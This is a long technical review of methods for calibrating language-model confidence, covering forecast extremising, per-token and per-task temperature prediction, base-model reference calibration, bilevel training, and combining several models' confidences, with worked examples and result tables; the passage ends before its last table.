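If both forecasters in the earlier example had read the same article, 0.70 would already be right, and α = 2 would raise it to 0.845. In general, suppose n forecasters all give the same forecast, and a fraction s of each one's evidence, measured in log-odds, is common to all. The shared evidence should count once and the rest n times, so the right power is α = s + n(1 − s).

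| Share of evidence in common | Right α, two forecasters | Right probability if both say 0.70 | Right α, ten forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0.845 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.72 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

For ten forecasters, α = √3 is right if they share about 92% of their evidence. That seems plausible for ten copies of one model searching the same news, but the share will differ between questions. The same problem arises with forecasts from different models.

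Forecasters also share the base rate as evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters each find independent evidence that raises the probability to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so the correct combined forecast is 36%. Extremising the average with α = 2 gives 6%, which is below the base rate, because the method moves forecasts away from 50% rather than from the base rate. Adding a constant that reflects the base rate, such as the one in Platt scaling or an offset for each question source, can reduce this error.

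The same correction made a newer forecaster worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 agent with web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. Extremising with α = √3 raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs lowered it by 6.6%. The correction had helped the AIA Forecaster when applied to an average of ten runs, but here it was applied to a single run. This difference fits the explanation based on averaging, but the model and the questions also changed, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

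Extremising also made related forecasts less consistent. When exactly one of a set of events must happen, their probabilities should add up to 1, and extremising increased the errors in this total by 28%. If three such events have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, extremising each one separately gives 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, which add up to only 0.77. The softmax form of temperature scaling avoids this by rescaling the probabilities together.

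Other forecasting models need different corrections. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, published in 2026, applied Platt scaling to stated forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, which reduced the ECE from 0.104 to 0.034. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, so the correction must have moved some forecasts across 50%, which extremising can't do. P(True) from Llama-3.3-70B had an ECE of 0.265 on this task, almost equal to its error rate of 27.4%. We would expect this if nearly all its forecasts were close to 0 or 1 rather than hedged towards 50%.

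Models can also differ on the same forecasting task. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had several models predict whether cancer trials would be completed. Their average forecasts were all too low, ranging from 65.8% for Claude to 71.4% for GPT-5.5, while 75.4% of the trials were completed. But DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always giving the overall completion rate. Platt scaling lowered its score to 0.148. A low average forecast therefore doesn't show that a model's probabilities are too close to 50%.

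### Opposite errors on medical and detective cases

*BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) fitted temperatures to the same models on two tasks. BALAR is a program that helps a language model gather information before it answers. The model proposes factors that could affect the answer and labels possible replies as likely, neutral or unlikely under each factor. The program turns these labels into numbers, picks the most informative question, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule after each reply.

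The medical task, iCraft-MD, has 140 patient cases with multiple-choice diagnoses. The detective task, AR-Bench-DC, has 100 murder cases with up to five suspects. For each case, the researchers fitted a temperature to the probabilities from all the other cases. Every fitted temperature was above 1 for the five models on the medical task (for example, 3.9) and below 1 for the three models on the detective task (for example, 0.47). Scaling reduced the ECE by factors of 1.4 to 6.0 on the medical cases and by less on the detective cases.

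All three models from the detective task were also tested on the medical one, so each needed opposite corrections on the two tasks. Differences in accuracy don't fully explain this. Qwen2.5-32B's most probable option was right in 62.9% of the medical cases and 63.0% of the detective cases, so the difference must lie in the probabilities it assigned.

BALAR computes those probabilities partly by multiplying the contributions of separate factors, which counts the same evidence more than once if the factors overlap. In runs with Qwen2.5-32B, it started with five factors for detective cases and rarely added any, but typically ended with six to nine for medical cases. More double counting could explain the overconfidence on the medical cases, though the researchers did not test this.

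The temperatures also apply only to the program's probabilities and would be wrong for the final answers, which BALAR gets from the language model in a separate step. With Qwen2.5-32B, these answers were right in 73.6% of medical cases but only 47.0% of detective cases.

### Losing confidence after opposing advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines how models revise their confidence after advice. Google's Gemma 3 12B first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave advice supposedly from another language model, stated that model's accuracy, and asked for a final choice. The researchers invented the adviser and its advice, which agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no answer. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%,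 and the second prompt either showed or hid Gemma's first answer. Each of the 36 resulting conditions used the same 2,000 questions.

The researchers measured confidence from the logits of the two answer letters, which they divided by a fitted temperature of 3.3 because the unscaled confidence was too high. They then compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer that starts from Gemma's initial confidence and updates it by Bayes' rule using the adviser's stated accuracy. The table shows the average difference, where positive numbers mean Gemma was overconfident.

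| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Gemma became more confident in its first answer when it was shown that answer, although seeing it added no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. Opposing advice reduced confidence far too much, on average by 2.58 times the correct amount when the first answer was hidden. Agreeing advice had close to the right effect in the same condition, at 1.10 times the correct amount.

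For example, if Gemma starts at 0.90 confidence and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds should fall from 9 to 9 × 3/7 = 3.9, a probability of 0.79. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave Gemma at 0.63. When its first answer was hidden and the adviser was no better than chance, Gemma usually switched answers if its initial confidence was below 0.77, although an ideal observer would ignore such advice. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.60 and 0.70 for an ideal observer.

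The word "criticism" in the paper's title describes these results only loosely, because Gemma was underconfident when its first answer was hidden and it couldn't see that the advice contradicted it. When it could see both, the boost from seeing its own answer partly cancelled the excess effect of opposing advice, and Gemma was slightly overconfident. It switched answers in 39.2% of these cases, compared with 85.0% when its first answer was hidden. Even so, after the researchers subtracted the boost, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had.

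A temperature fitted to first answers can't correct these errors, because their direction depends on what happened earlier in the conversation, so each type of exchange would need its own correction. GPT-4o showed the same two biases. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that, among newer models, Gemini 3 Pro was stable when challenged, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction.

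### Does the pattern follow the model, the signal or the task?

All three matter in question answering. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four groups: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of specific words from books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in every group, though the effect was small. The model's accuracy was 76.0% and its ECE was 0.069, so its average confidence must have been at least 69%.

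Whether a model is underconfident or overconfident can depend on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was heavily overconfident on the much harder HLE. In *ConfidenceBench*, strong models were underconfident on the unknowable questions because they stated 25%, the chance of a random guess among four options, but guessed right much more often. The kind of event a model predicts also affects its calibration. Khaitan, Ortega and Fowl (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate for the 87 it attempted was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. Letting the model pick the problems probably widened this gap, because it would tend to choose those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

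Models also differ when the task and signal are the same. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions in *ConfidenceBench*, with an overall ECE of 0.344. Overconfidence is still common among the newest models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six developers on question answering, and 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, while Claude Fable 5 used a wider range.

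A model can appear overconfident by one measure of confidence and underconfident by another, even on the same questions. On questions with six correct answers, Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence was far above its accuracy, while agreement between its samples was far below it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult ten-option questions. Confidence expressed in words can also be too low when agreement between samples is high. In an example from *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same correct answer in repeated samples, but the scoring method assigned it low confidence because of phrases such as "I think" and "not completely confident".

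## Can the temperature be predicted instead of fitted to labelled answers?

The temperature can be predicted without labelled answers, though usually less precisely. Most of the temperatures described so far were fitted to questions with known answers, ideally from the same task. Researchers have tried to do without those answers in three ways: predicting a temperature for each token, predicting one for each new task, and adjusting a model's confidence to match that of its base model (the same model before any training beyond text prediction). The second and third work almost as well as a fitted temperature on multiple-choice exams, but they can leave much larger errors on open-ended factual questions.

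### A temperature for every token

Only a few tokens in a long reply carry the facts. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that a single temperature fitted to all the tokens therefore leaves those few overconfident. Their method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS), adds a small network on top of the language model. The best version of this network was a single transformer layer with the same design as the language model's layers. Its input is the model's last hidden states, the vectors from which the model computes its logits. For each token, the network outputs a number a, and ATS multiplies that token's logits by e^a. The temperature is therefore e^(−a), which is always positive.

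ATS gives all the candidates for one token the same temperature, so their order stays the same. But it gives different answers different temperatures, so it can change how answers rank by confidence.

The researchers trained this layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a general collection of instructions with reference answers, and tested it on other tasks. They replaced log loss with a "selective smoothing" loss that depends on whether the model's first choice matches the reference token:

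loss if it matches = −(1 − w) × log p(reference token)

loss if it doesn't = −w × (log p₁ + … + log p_V) / V

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The second line is lowest when all tokens are equally likely, so a wrong first choice always pushes the temperature up. Log loss can push it down even when the first choice is wrong. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07, and the second is right. Log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 0.69, which raises the probability of the right token to 0.45 and that of the wrong first choice to 0.52.

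The weight w acts like the constant in Platt scaling. If the first choice is right with probability q, and the model could produce any distribution, the loss would be lowest when the first choice has odds of about

((1 − w) / w) × q / (1 − q)

With w = 0.5, these are the true odds. If q is 0.7, a weight of 0.1 would give a confidence of 0.95, and a weight of 0.6 would give 0.61. The actual confidence tends to be lower than these values because a temperature can't spread the remaining probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, the ECE fell from 0.197 at w = 0.1 to 0.125 at 0.5 and 0.113 at 0.6, but the highest weight made results on TriviaQA worse.

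The table gives the ECE with w = 0.5. Confidence is the probability of the answer letter on MMLU and the average token probability on the other two tasks.

| Model | Task | Uncorrected | One temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
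| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

ATS had a lower ECE than the single temperature in every row, often by a wide margin. But its Brier score was worse for Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA (0.200 compared with 0.185).

The comparison also favours ATS because Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature by log loss but trained ATS with a new loss. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, ECE was 0.270 with the single temperature and 0.125 with ATS. When they trained ATS by log loss too, its ECE was 0.226. Separate temperatures therefore account for about 0.04 of the improvement and the new loss for about 0.10. A single temperature fitted with the new loss might have achieved much of the gain.

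### A temperature for an unseen task

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predicted one temperature for each task. Their method trains a small network on many tasks with known answers, then applies it to a new task for which only the questions are available. The network's input is the language model's hidden state at the end of a question, and its output is a positive number. The task's temperature is the average of these numbers over its questions:

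T(task) = (ψ(question 1) + … + ψ(question N)) / N

where ψ is the network. For each training task, the network's parameters minimize

log loss of the right answers at T(task) − λ × log g(T(task))

The function g is a wide Gamma distribution that peaks at 1, so it only weakly discourages extreme temperatures. Only the training objective uses the correct answers, so a new task needs no labelled answers.

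The researchers tested Llama-2-Chat 7B on the 57 subjects of MMLU. For each subject, they trained the network on the other 56 and then tested it on that one. They also ran tests on six held-out datasets of free-form questions from the MRQA collection, using a version of P(True) as the confidence signal.

| Correction | MMLU, ECE | MMLU, log loss | MRQA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 1.760 | 0.127 |
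| One temperature fitted to other tasks | 0.119 | 1.253 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 1.220 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted to the tested task's labels | 0.062 | 1.205 | 0.029 |

Thermometer lowered the ECE on all 57 MMLU subjects, but a single temperature borrowed from the other subjects achieved most of that improvement. Predicting the temperature closed about 70% of the remaining gap between the borrowed temperature and one fitted to labelled answers on MMLU, but only about 15% on MRQA. On 23 tasks from the more varied BIG-bench, Thermometer was no better than the borrowed temperature for this model, within the margin of error. For FLAN-T5-XL, which has a different architecture, Thermometer had the lower ECE on 20 of the 23 tasks.

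With fewer than around 30 labelled answers from the new task, Thermometer had a lower average ECE on MMLU than a temperature fitted to those answers. We would expect this, because a temperature estimated from even 50 answers is uncertain. But Thermometer needs labels from other tasks. Its results improved sharply when the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that. A network trained with the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so one round of training can be enough for a whole family of models.

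Shen and colleagues also tried using a separate predicted temperature for each question instead of averaging over the task. The results were slightly but consistently worse. The prediction for any one question is noisy, and averaging removes most of the noise.

### The base model as a reference

A third approach uses no labelled answers. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often worsens calibration, so the base model's probabilities can show how confident the post-trained model should be.

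In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tried choosing the temperature that minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base model's probabilities and the post-trained model's scaled probabilities, averaged over unlabelled questions. The resulting temperatures were too high and left the post-trained models underconfident.

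The problem arises on questions where the base and post-trained models choose different answers. When they agree, they are right or wrong together, so the base model's confidence is relevant to both. When they disagree, the base model gives most of its probability to another answer, so matching its probabilities lowers the post-trained model's confidence, even if post-training has corrected the base model's mistake.

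Suppose a base model and a post-trained model answer the same 100 questions, each with two options. The base model gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and gets 70 right, so it is calibrated. The post-trained model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. The two models agree on 80 questions and get 63 of those right. On the other 20, the post-trained model is right 13 times and the base model 7 times, so the post-trained model gets 76 right in total.

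| Questions used for the fit | Temperature | Scaled confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 6.0 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| The 80 with agreement | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Luo and colleagues' method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), uses only the questions on which the two models agree. In this example it removes more than half of the error. The remaining six points are the difference between the two models' accuracies, which can't be inferred from the base model's confidence.

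The paper also contains a proof that disagreement can push the temperature up without limit. It states that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. This is true for two options but not always for more. Suppose the post-trained model's logits are 3, 2.9 and −5, and the base model's probabilities are 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The condition holds, but the best temperature is about 2.2, because both models give the third option very little probability. The correct condition is that the average logit, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than the unweighted average. Disagreements often meet this condition, and when the researchers fitted a temperature to disagreements alone, it kept climbing.

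DACA reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct over the MMLU subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% for a temperature fitted with labels. The labelled fit probably did worse because it estimated a separate temperature for each subject from few questions. The reference model can be unrelated to the model being calibrated. With the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the reference, DACA cut the ECE of GPT-4o on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

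Leaving out disagreements wastes data, and the questions that remain are not typical. In the example above, the post-trained model is right on 79% of the questions where the models agree but only 65% of the others, yet a temperature fitted to the first group is applied to both. In a follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers therefore try to use every question. They compared the option probabilities implied by the two models' hidden states at each layer. These stayed similar at every layer when the models agreed, but diverged abruptly at an intermediate layer when they disagreed.

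Their method, Dual-Align, still fits one temperature, but it adds a second term to the objective, with more weight when the split is sharper. This term measures how evenly the logit of the predicted token is spread over the layers after the split, and pulls the post-trained model's value towards the base model's. Raising the temperature makes the spread more even, up to a maximum, so the term is usually smallest at a finite temperature, which avoids the runaway temperatures of the first approach. The table shows the ECE on multiple-choice questions.

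| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% |

For the first two models, Dual-Align came close to the 1.5% and 2.3% given by a temperature fitted with labels. But matching the spread over layers is not guaranteed to make confidence match accuracy, and the evidence that it does comes from these results.

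### When the reference is itself miscalibrated

DACA copies the base model's calibration errors. If the base model in the example had a confidence of 0.70 but was right only 55% of the time, DACA would choose the same temperature, and the problem would not be visible without labels. The theory behind DACA assumes a perfectly calibrated base model.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how far base models can be trusted outside multiple-choice exams. The simpler of its two methods, BaseCal-ReEval, gives the post-trained model's answer to the base model and averages the probabilities the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. This average replaces the original confidence, so the method uses no temperature, but it requires running a second model on every answer.

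The other method, BaseCal-Proj, avoids most of that computation. The researchers trained a linear function on unlabelled questions to convert the post-trained model's last hidden states into those of the base model. The converted states then go through the base model's output layer to give token probabilities. The table shows the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first four datasets contain factual questions with free-form answers.

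| Dataset | Own token probabilities | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, using the base model worked nearly as well as using labels. On the other three datasets, BaseCal-ReEval roughly halved the calibration error but left two to five times as much as a temperature fitted to labels. The base model might be better calibrated on its own answers, since here it scored text written by another model, and average token probability also measures how expected the wording is. Without labels, a user couldn't have told which datasets the method worked well on.

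Both versions of BaseCal did better than DACA on MMLU for Llama, and BaseCal-ReEval also did better for the other two models. DACA is designed for multiple choice, so it has no results on the other datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the baseline temperature fitted to labelled answers left an ECE of 0.226, while DACA, which also fits a single temperature, reached 0.070. The labelled fit evidently went wrong, so beating it in that case is weak evidence for BaseCal.

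BaseCal works better with larger models. On TriviaQA, the ECE of BaseCal-ReEval fell from 0.112 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.044 with the 72-billion-parameter version. BaseCal requires access to the base model, or at least its output layer, which companies with closed models rarely provide.

For Llama, a temperature fitted to labelled answers from a different dataset still had a lower average ECE than BaseCal-Proj, which uses no labels. Tan and colleagues emphasize that BaseCal-Proj transfers well. When they trained it on one of the four factual datasets and tested it on another, its average ECE hardly changed, while that of the labelled temperature rose by 0.089. But the labelled temperature had an average ECE of only 0.063 when the datasets matched, so the increase brings it to about 0.15, compared with about 0.20 for BaseCal-Proj.

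### One temperature against many, judged by meaning

ATS has far more parameters than a single temperature, but its advantage over a single temperature disappeared in a later comparison. Lamb and colleagues compared a single fitted temperature, ATS, and a form of Platt scaling that has a slope and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. They tested the methods on confidence in the meaning of an answer, and one of their measures was agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers.

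The model sampled its ten answers at the fitted calibration temperature, so changing that temperature also changed the answers' text. The table shows the calibration error, computed with an equal number of answers in each bin.

| Model | Dataset | Temperature of 1 | One fitted temperature | Platt scaling per token | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
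| | Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| | SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.155 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| | SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Ministral-8B | TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| | Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| | SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.112 |

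The single temperature had the lowest error in all six comparisons on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On SQuAD, the models in this study could read a passage containing the answer, got about 95% right and were already well calibrated. The fitted temperature raised the error there, slightly for two models and clearly for the third, but it improved discrimination, with Qwen's AUROC rising from 0.53 to 0.73. Applying a temperature to a finished score of this kind could not have improved discrimination. Here the model wrote new answers, and at a higher temperature the wrong ones apparently varied more than the right ones.

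The paper also reports that a fixed temperature of 0.5 had a lower error than a temperature of 1 on the first two datasets. This is puzzling because lower temperatures make samples agree more, which should worsen overconfidence. The comparison among the fitted methods is probably more reliable than the one with this fixed temperature.

Lamb and colleagues attribute the failure of ATS to filler tokens such as punctuation and common words. These outnumber the tokens that carry meaning, so a layer with millions of parameters can lower its training loss by adjusting their temperatures. As evidence, they report that ATS often reached a training loss near zero but did worse on confidence in meaning than the single temperature, which had a higher loss. The near-zero loss fits this account, because the average can be that low only if the model already predicts almost all the tokens correctly. No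 temperature can make a second choice more probable than the first, so every token with a wrong first choice has a log loss of at least 0.69. However, they didn't test ATS with the filler tokens removed, which would have given more direct evidence.

Xie and colleagues had also blamed filler tokens, but for the failure of the single temperature. Both explanations could be right, because the studies differ in several ways:

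- **Target.** ATS did well on the probabilities of answer letters and on average token probabilities, computed for text that the original model had already written. The later study measured how often newly sampled answers agreed in meaning.
- **Data.** The ATS study fitted every method to Alpaca, whose long replies contain many filler tokens, then tested it on other tasks. The later study used about 60,000 short answers from each tested dataset, where a larger share of the tokens carries the answer.
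- **Loss.** In the ATS study, only ATS had the selective smoothing loss. In the later one, every method could use either that loss or log loss, and the researchers chose between them by the Brier score on 2,000 further questions.

The third difference removes one of the advantages ATS had in its original test, and the second should help the single temperature. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. When labelled questions from the task are available, the evidence favours a single temperature for confidence in the meaning of short answers. That temperature was fitted to tens of thousands of labelled questions, so the result doesn't show that labels are unnecessary.

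### Training the model along with its calibration parameters

A fitted temperature often fails on a new task. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tried to change the model itself so that one adjustment would suit many tasks. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and constant, and trains these together with the model's weights. The problem has two levels, which is why they call it bilevel:

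- At the lower level, the weights minimize log loss on training questions, given the current multipliers and constants.
- At the upper level, the multipliers and constants maximize the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, which needs no labels.

Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every change at the upper level, so CALM approximates the solution with a few training steps at the lower level. The entropy objective reduces overconfidence, but its optimum is equal probability for every option rather than calibrated confidence, and only the lower level keeps the model from reaching that point. The researchers also used ECE to choose the training settings, so the whole procedure did use labels.

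They tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice exam questions. In one experiment they fitted each method to Alpaca, and in the other to questions from the same collection as the test. The table shows the ECE.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, from Alpaca | CALM, from Alpaca | Temperature, from exam questions | CALM, from exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
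| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

With training data from Alpaca, CALM calibrated three of the four models better than temperature scaling did, and temperature scaling left two models worse calibrated than they were without correction. With exam questions as training data, temperature scaling was better on all four models, by a factor of almost eight for Llama, even though it fits only one parameter and CALM retrains the model.

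The largest gains over the Alpaca temperature were the least certain. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, results varied much more for Llama and Mistral than for the other two models. On Mistral, replacing the separate multipliers and constants with a single learned temperature raised the ECE from 0.082 to 0.314. The researchers take this as support for the larger set of parameters, but Mistral is one of the two models with unstable results.

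CALM changes the model's weights and therefore its answers, so it is no longer a post-hoc correction. Training on Alpaca lowered Mistral's accuracy on the exam questions from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's from 66.8% to 64.5%. Training on exam questions raised the accuracy of all four models by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. CALM also requires the model's weights and the hardware to train them, so users of a closed model can't apply it. Because training produces a new model, any calibration function fitted to the old one has to be refitted.

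Jin and colleagues also tested free-form answers, training on factual questions from PopQA and measuring confidence in the meaning of an answer on TriviaQA. The average calibration error over the four models fell from 0.085 to 0.067, with most of the improvement in Vicuna and Mistral. The comparison didn't include temperature scaling, although Lamb and colleagues had found that a single temperature fitted to TriviaQA worked well for this kind of confidence on that dataset.

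## Does per-model calibration improve decisions that combine several models?

Per-model calibration often improves decisions that combine several models, because raw confidence gives too much weight to overconfident models. In the experiments below, the gains range from one or two percentage points in debates to 14 points in choosing among programs written by 18 models. However, calibrating each model doesn't make their combined confidence accurate, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

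### Adding corrected log-odds

Suppose several models answer a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the models' errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, the combined odds of "yes" are the product of the odds from each model. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so

combined log-odds of yes = sum over models of s(m) × logit(c(m)) / T(m)

Here c(m) is the raw confidence of model m, T(m) is its temperature, and s(m) is +1 if the model answers yes and −1 if it answers no.

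The earlier Model A has a temperature of 2, and Model B has a temperature of 0.5. A answers yes with a confidence of 0.9, which becomes 0.75 after correction. B answers no with a confidence of 0.8, which becomes 0.94.

| Confidence used | Odds of yes from A | Odds of yes from B | Combined odds | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 9 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Corrected | 3 | 1/16 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

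The factor 1/T(m) is the weight of each model's vote. In this example, the answer changes from yes to no when A's temperature is more than 1.59 times B's. The decision depends only on the ratio of the temperatures. Doubling both would halve the combined log-odds, which would move the confidence towards 0.5 without changing the decision.

Each model's log-odds include the base rate, so the sum over n models counts it n times. If the two answers are not equally likely beforehand, we correct for this by subtracting (n − 1) × logit(base rate) from the sum.

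Averaging the corrected probabilities would also favour no here, with a 0.40 probability of yes. Adding log-odds and averaging probabilities differ more when the models agree. If two independent models both answer yes with a corrected confidence of 0.75, averaging gives 0.75, which is underconfident, while adding their log-odds gives 0.90.

### Learning each model's correction during use

Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, describes a program that learns corrections from the outcomes of earlier answers, so it needs no separate calibration set. The results here come from the version of 8 October 2026. MARGIN divides stated confidence into three bands of equal width. For each model and band, it keeps a running average of accuracy and another of stated confidence. After every outcome, it updates both:

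new average = 0.96 × old average + 0.04 × new value

Older answers gradually lose influence, and the averages mostly reflect the last 25 or so answers in that band. The correction is a ratio:

factor = average accuracy / average stated confidence

If a model has been right 60% of the time at an average confidence of 0.90, the factor is 0.67 and a new confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.60. The program caps corrected confidence at 1.

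A band with few answers gives an unreliable factor, so MARGIN mixes it with an overall factor calculated from all of the model's bands. The band's own factor has a weight of n/(n + 100), where n is the number of answers in the band. For example, if a band has 100 answers and a factor of 0.5, and the overall factor is 0.8, the mixed factor is 0.65.

Armstrong proves that updating faster after failures to punish overconfidence biases the estimated accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time and failures count twice as much as successes, the estimate settles around 67%.

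MARGIN adds up the corrected confidences of the models that gave each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. It adds probabilities instead of log-odds, so two models at 0.5 outweigh one at 0.9. With log-odds, a confidence of 0.5 would add zero to the total. That would be right for a yes-or-no question, but two models rarely write the same program by chance, so a match is evidence that the program is correct even when each model's confidence is only 0.5.

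### Choosing among 18 programmers

Armstrong tested MARGIN on three sets of programming tasks. For each task, 18 models wrote a program and stated their confidence in it, and automated tests determined which programs were correct. MARGIN started with no history and learned each model's factor as it went. "More confident model right" covers only pairs of answers to the same task in which one was right and the other wrong, and ties in confidence count as half.

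| Tasks | ECE, raw | ECE, corrected | More confident model right, raw | Corrected | Chosen program right, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.128 | 0.020 | 46.5% | 81.7% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| MBPP | 0.175 | 0.019 | 49.9% | 81.3% | 87.9% | 92.3% |
| BigCodeBench (hard subset) | 0.727 | 0.130 | 42.4% | 63.4% | 13.9% | 27.9% |

On BigCodeBench, picking the more confident model was worse than choosing at random. Models with higher average confidence tended to have lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.69. Correcting each model's confidence doubled the share of tasks on which the chosen program worked. Among the nine models that ran on cloud services, however, the more confident one was right in 45.7% of pairs, which is not clearly below chance.

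The small gain on HumanEval is within the margin of error, partly because of how the selection program broke ties. Answers count as the same only if their code matches almost exactly, and many models output the same round percentages as their confidence. Raw confidence therefore left the top answer tied on 60% to 79% of tasks, and the selection program broke ties by the fixed order of the models' names. With random tie-breaking, correction would have raised the share of correct choices by 8.8 points on HumanEval, 10.6 on MBPP and 12.8 on BigCodeBench.

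Much of this improvement may come from learning which models are good, rather than from better use of their confidence. In related tests on BigCodeBench, ECE hardly changed with a single band instead of three, even though a single band reduces a model's correction to one multiplier based on its track record. Armstrong compared the choices only with those based on raw confidence. A vote weighted by each model's recent accuracy, ignoring stated confidence, would also have been a useful comparison. The experiment also doesn't show that using 18 models is better than using the best one alone.

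### When simpler methods do better

Armstrong also compared MARGIN's calibration with that of five other methods that learn from the same outcomes. In one test, the methods learned from nine models' answers to HumanEval before moving to the much harder BigCodeBench. In another, they started on BigCodeBench with no history and used all 18 models. The table shows the ECE on BigCodeBench.

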